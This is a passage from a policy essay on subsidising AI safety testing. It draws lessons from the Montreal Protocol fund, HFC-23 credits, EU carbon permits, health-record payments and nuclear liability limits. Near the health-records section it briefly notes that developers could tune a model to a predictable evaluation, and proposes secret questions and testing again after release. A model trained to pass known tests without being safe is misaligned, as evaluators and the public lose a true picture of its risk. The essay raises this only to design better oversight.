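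Careless AI development is also hard to observe, but invoices for outside tests and chips are fairly easy to check. A government could therefore subsidise the tests and charge developers for the compute they use in frontier training. A 10% charge on a $1 billion training run would raise $100 million, enough for five testing programmes like Alder's. If θ is high, the charge alone would make AI safer.

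Subsidies also raise the question of whether polluters deserve the money. In the chapter *Taxes versus subsidies* of a 1988 book, Baumol and Oates compare a polluter that asks for help to a robber who wants his victims to pay for his reform. They accept that some polluters deserve more sympathy, such as the owner of a factory that was built far from any town and later surrounded by houses. Similarly, a small AI developer that has never caused harm and faces a new testing law has a better claim to a subsidy than a rich one that chose to spend its money elsewhere.

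### When to use a subsidy

A subsidy should accompany a common rule when the rule requires something useful that some developers can't afford. Once the rule ensures that testing doesn't put a developer behind its rivals, the subsidy has to cover only part of the price of the tests. The money should go toward the tests, up to a limit for each company. If the subsidy might draw many developers into the race or keep them there, a charge on frontier training should help fund it. Governments should also pay for research into better safety methods, because a rule can't require companies to use a method that nobody has invented yet.

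A subsidy can replace a rule when regulators don't yet know what to require, or when companies already bear most of the cost of their own mistakes, as the travel agencies do. A subsidy may also be the best available policy where legislators refuse to regulate, although it is an expensive way to stop a race, as the $540 million bill for Alder and Birch showed.

Governments should not offer cheap compute without safety conditions unless they have good evidence that safety keeps up with performance. They should also avoid backing one developer because it seems slightly more careful than the rest, and avoid paying rich companies for work the law already requires. If a company asks for compute on safety grounds, the government can offer to pay for an outside evaluator's compute instead.

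## What happened when governments paid for safety in other industries?

An evaluator's invoice is a good basis for a subsidy because the government can see what it is buying. Older subsidies for safety and clean production paid for other things, such as converted factories, tonnes of destroyed gas and hospital software. Their success depended heavily on what a company had to do to get the money.

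### A trade ban and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used them. If rich countries alone had stopped making these chemicals, factories elsewhere could have taken over the business, which is the same leakage that threatens AI rules.

To discourage countries from staying out, the Montreal Protocol banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and some products containing them, with non-members. It gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries cover the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer ones. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $3 million to stop using CFCs, and its new equipment would save $1 million in running costs,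 the Fund would pay the remaining $2 million. The owner would pay for any expansion of the factory.

The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for its first three years and has $965 million for 2024 to 2026. By June 2026 it had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that governments were due to negotiate the next three-year budget in November.

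Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the world has stopped making almost all of the chemicals the treaty originally targeted. Many of these chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases. The Fund estimates that it has paid only $0.07 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, cites this figure, which is based on $3.63 billion of payments through 2021 and so implies a reduction of about 52 billion tonnes. The Fund is assessing its own work, and some factories would have switched without its help because of the trade ban or because good substitutes became available. But even if the Fund caused only a tenth of the reduction, it paid $0.70 a tonne, which is still very cheap.

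Nobody can separate the effects of the ban and the money exactly, because countries faced both at once. China and India joined only after the members had agreed to create the Fund, so the ban alone was probably not enough to persuade them.

An AI agreement could copy this pairing by restricting chip sales to countries that stay out and paying for safety tests in poorer countries that join. Enforcement would be harder than funding. The Fund's current budget would pay for 48 testing programmes like Alder's, but customs officers can't find a downloaded model the way they can find a cylinder of CFCs. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, whereas nobody can yet sell developers a method for making a very capable model safe.

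### Paying by the tonne for HFC-23

A related scheme went badly wrong. From 2006, a United Nations programme called the Clean Development Mechanism rewarded factories in developing countries for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas about 14,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. The gas is an unintended by-product of making a refrigerant called HCFC-22, and factories can capture and burn it at little cost. A factory earned 11,700 carbon credits for each tonne it destroyed and could sell them to companies in rich countries, which used them to cover their own emissions. European companies used 46 million HFC-23 credits in 2009 alone, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010).

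The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024) cites a 2007 estimate that the credits would bring in €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost €100 million. The true cost may have been higher. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) puts the equipment for one factory at about $13.6 million, or roughly $260 million for all 19 projects, which is still a small fraction of what the credits were worth. Factories were earning almost twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant.

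They could also earn more by producing more waste. Take a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and sells its credits at €12:

| HFC-23 as a share of refrigerant output | HFC-23 destroyed | Income from credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (close to what a well-run American factory achieved) | 140 tonnes | €20 million |
| 3% | 300 tonnes | €42 million |

Cutting its waste to the lower level would cost this factory €22 million a year.

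To prevent abuse, the programme's officials barred new factories and set a yearly limit for most of the others, based on past production and the lowest past share of waste, capped at 3%. But they announced the programme in 2003 and based the limits on records up to 2004, so owners had time to raise their own limits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that one factory stopped making refrigerant when it reached its limit and started again when it could earn more credits.

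Munnings and colleagues think critics exaggerate the damage. The limits stayed fixed while the industry grew, so many factories also destroyed gas for which they got no credit. In the version of their model closest to the real programme, the net effect ranges from about 118 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 503 million fewer, with a middle estimate of almost exactly zero. The programme was designed to have no net effect, because each credit let its buyer emit another tonne. But the middle estimate depends on one industry expert's opinion of how fast a factory's emissions would otherwise have grown. Even if the credits matched real cuts on average, the buyers paid many times what it cost to destroy the gas.

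The evidence of abuse is stronger in Russia, which took part in a sister scheme. Two Russian projects produced much more waste in 2011, after the scheme stopped limiting how much waste could earn credits. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports Schneider's estimate that Russian factories received 28 to 33 million credits too many.

Some of the profits also helped the industry expand, as Baumol and Oates would have predicted. India's largest producer of the refrigerant used its credit income to build a chemical complex that included another refrigerant plant. China's government taxed the credits at 65% and collected almost $2 billion, so it had a reason to want the payments to continue.

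The EU stopped accepting the credits in April 2013. Their price collapsed, and many factories threatened to release the gas. The Multilateral Fund later paid much less for some of the same work. A Mexican factory that had earned about $136 million from credits got $3.8 million through its government in 2021, on condition that it kept its emissions below a strict limit. The comparison slightly overstates the Fund's savings, because the factory had already bought equipment to destroy the gas.

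Since 2020, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required factories to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Yet atmospheric measurements imply emissions of 13,900 tonnes in 2022, when known sources could account for at most about 3,500. Requiring destruction costs the public less than buying credits, but someone still has to check what each factory releases.

A government would repeat the mistake if it paid Birch for every dangerous behaviour the company found and removed from its own model, because Birch would earn more by starting with a worse model. A prize for outsiders who find faults is safer, as long as they can't share the money with the developer's staff. The timing of a tax credit also matters. If Congress announced in June that it would reward increases over this year's safety spending, Alder could postpone some of its research until January to claim a larger credit.

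### Free carbon permits in Europe

Since 2005, the EU has made power stations and factories hand over a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell these permits. Steelmakers complained that foreign rivals did not have to pay, so the EU gave steelmakers and other industries exposed to foreign competition most of their permits for free.

A free permit can still give a company a reason to pollute less. Suppose the EU gives a steelmaker 1.5 permits for each tonne of steel it makes, based on what the cleanest plants emit, and a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €50. If the plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, it must buy another half a permit for €25. If it cuts its emissions to 1.2 tonnes, it can sell the remaining 0.3 permits for €15. Each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids therefore saves or earns it €50. The free permits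 lower the cost of making steel in Europe but, unlike the HFC-23 credits, do not reward pollution.

But the EU also gave free permits to companies that did not need protection. In the early years most power stations got them, although they faced little competition from outside the EU. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands added 60% to 100% of the price of their permits to electricity prices, even though they had received the permits for free. Most power companies have had to buy their permits since 2013.

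The evidence that production would otherwise have moved abroad is weak. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) compared trade flows and found no sign that the system had caused leakage. The free permits may have worked, or few factories may ever have been likely to leave, since permits were cheap for much of the period and moving a steelworks is expensive.

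The EU is now replacing free permits with a charge at the border. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed money for the emissions from making these goods, minus any carbon price the producer paid at home. They pay by buying certificates, and will start buying those for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The law that created the charge also gradually removes free permits for European producers of the same goods by 2034. The charge protects these producers from foreign rivals when they sell in Europe, but not when they export to countries without a carbon price.

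Given what happened with the free permits, governments should be wary of paying AI developers just for saying they face foreign competition, since every developer can point to Moonshot. A government should at least ask which customers the developer would lose and stop paying once foreign models face the same tests.

A border charge itself would suit AI less well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a government can reasonably charge for it and use the money to cut emissions elsewhere. But if Birch pays a fee instead of testing its model, the model is no safer. To remove Birch's advantage, the fee would also have to match the full $320 million that testing alone costs Alder. Requiring the tests as a condition of sale is simpler.

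### Paying hospitals to replace paper records

In 2009 the United States offered hospitals and doctors money to switch from paper to electronic health records, which can warn a doctor that two drugs are dangerous together. The payments began in 2011. To qualify, a doctor or hospital had to use certified software and report "meaningful use" of it, such as recording certain patient data electronically.

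Doctors who qualified by 2012 under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, could collect payments for up to five years. Those who started in 2014 could collect for only three. From 2015, doctors who did not qualify received lower Medicare fees.

Hospitals eventually received $21.8 billion and office-based providers $16.2 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*. The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*.

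Some of them would have switched anyway. To find out how many, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that could get the money with hospitals that could not. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives their results:

| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption before the payments | Yearly rise after | Change |
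|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible | 3.2 percentage points | 14.2 points | 11.0 |
| 851 ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 |

If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up as much as ineligible ones did, the payments added about 8 of the 14.2 points a year, so additionality was about 55%. Over five years, that is roughly 1,660 extra hospitals. The government had paid about $21 billion by then, or almost $13 million per extra hospital.

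These figures depend on the two groups being similar, and they were not very similar. Psychiatric hospitals, for example, were ineligible. Only 15% of them had even a basic system by 2015, but *Exploring association between certified EHRs adoption and patient experience* lists other possible reasons, such as worries about confidentiality and notes that are hard to fit into a standard form. General hospitals were already switching faster before the payments began, and the gap might have widened even without them. The estimated effect is so large that the payments almost certainly helped a lot, but the 55% could easily be too high.

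*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* describes the evidence on whether the records made patients safer as stronger than the evidence on costs or patient satisfaction. GAO's *Electronic Health Record Programs* (2014) reported that more providers were taking part but that the government still needed to act to improve the quality of care. Critics called the programme a "check the box" exercise because it paid for completing required steps rather than for better results. It also did little to get hospitals to share data, so a patient who moved between two subsidised hospitals could still arrive without a usable record.

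Doctors reported their own compliance, and officials did little to check it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) examined a random sample of 100 doctors and found that 14 had received money without meeting the requirements. The auditors estimated that $729 million of the $6.1 billion Medicare had paid to such professionals, about 12%, was improper. Many of these doctors may have used the software properly but failed to keep the paperwork, which officials had not asked to see.

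Electronic health record companies had to pass a certification test, and at least one allegedly cheated. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government accused eClinicalWorks of typing the test's 16 drug codes into its software instead of making it able to look up any drug. The government also alleged that the software failed a requirement to let doctors move patient data to another company's system. The company and some of its employees settled without any finding of liability. The programme was also supposed to check how certified products performed in real hospitals, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* notes that these later evaluations "were never effective".

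AI developers could also prepare a model for a predictable test, so evaluators would need to keep some questions secret and test the model again after release. The timetable is still worth copying. A government could pay half the cost of outside tests in the first year and a quarter in the second, then fine developers that still did not test. This would give small developers money when they needed it most and large ones a reason not to wait. The government should set a common format for the results before paying anyone, since hospitals had much less reason to make their systems compatible once they had been paid.

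### A limit on liability for nuclear accidents

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, promised government money for damage beyond that coverage, and limited the total that victims could claim.

Reactor operators now cover most of the cost. Each site has $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what to do for the remaining victims. Congress renewed the system in 2024 for another 40 years.

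The limit works as a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The subsidy doesn't appear in any budget, and estimates of its size vary widely. In 1990 Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998 Heyes and Liston-Heyes found an error in that calculation and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000.

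The main difficulty in valuing the subsidy is that serious accidents are so rare. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a 1981 study which inferred from insurers' prices that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. If one such accident in a hundred caused $100 billion of damage above the liability limit, the subsidy would be worth $2.5 million per reactor per year by the insurers' estimate and $50,000 by the government's. A review of actual incidents in 1992 found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

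In theory, the limit makes operators less careful because they won't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Its defenders can respond that an accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and that a federal regulator can shut down a badly run plant. Owners also have a reason to watch each other, since all of them must contribute after a large accident at any plant.

Insurers also put some pressure on operators. Their joint organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, inspects the sites it covers and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that its ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's findings and with the industry's own safety index. This is good evidence that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but weaker evidence that higher premiums make plants safer, because an operator that the regulator was already criticising had to improve anyway. Nobody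 has been able to compare American reactors with similar ones that faced unlimited liability and the same inspectors, so it is still disputed how the liability limit affects the care operators take.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry a lot of insurance against a few kinds of catastrophe, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers owned together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Each developer would then have a reason to care whether the others tested their models, just as reactor owners have a reason to care about safety at each other's plants.

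Insurance could stop a race by itself only if developers and their insurers had to pay a very large share of the damage. With a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, Alder would accept the cost of being the only developer to test only if its insurer charged it less for testing and together they had to pay at least $32 billion of the damage. That is twice what the whole American nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Nuclear insurers also had decades of inspections to learn from, while an AI insurer would be guessing at the 1 in 100. Insurance could add to a common rule but probably not replace it.

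### Equipment, effort or results

These programmes paid for very different things, and some were much easier to check than others:

| Programme | What earned the support | How officials could check it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Equipment: converting a factory | Visit the factory and track sales of the chemicals | Some factories would have converted anyway |
| HFC-23 credits | Results: each tonne of gas destroyed | Measure the gas going into the incinerator | Factories could produce more gas in order to destroy it |
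| European free permits | Production in Europe | Check output and emissions | Some companies were never likely to leave |
| Health records | Equipment and effort: using certified software | Test the software and audit the users | Tests were predictable and audits rare |
| Nuclear liability limit | Running a licensed and insured reactor | Inspect the reactor | Nobody knows how much the support is worth |

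The HFC-23 credits were the most wasteful of the five, even though they paid for results. Officials could accurately measure how much gas a factory destroyed, but the reward also depended on how much gas it would have made without the payments, which they could not measure. Paying developers to make an AI model less risky would be harder still, because nobody can measure the remaining risk either.

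Effort is also hard to check, because a doctor could tick a box without changing how she worked, just as a developer can relabel ordinary research as safety work. An inspector can at least look at equipment. The closest equivalent to equipment in AI is a specific service from an outside party, such as testing a model or inspecting the security of the computers that hold its weights.

Even then, the health-record programme is a reason not to pay everything on the day the software passes. If the government refunds $10 million of Cedar's testing costs, it could pay $5 million when the evaluator delivers its report. It would pay the rest three months after release, once a different evaluator had run new tests on the model customers were using and found no serious fault that the first evaluator should have caught.
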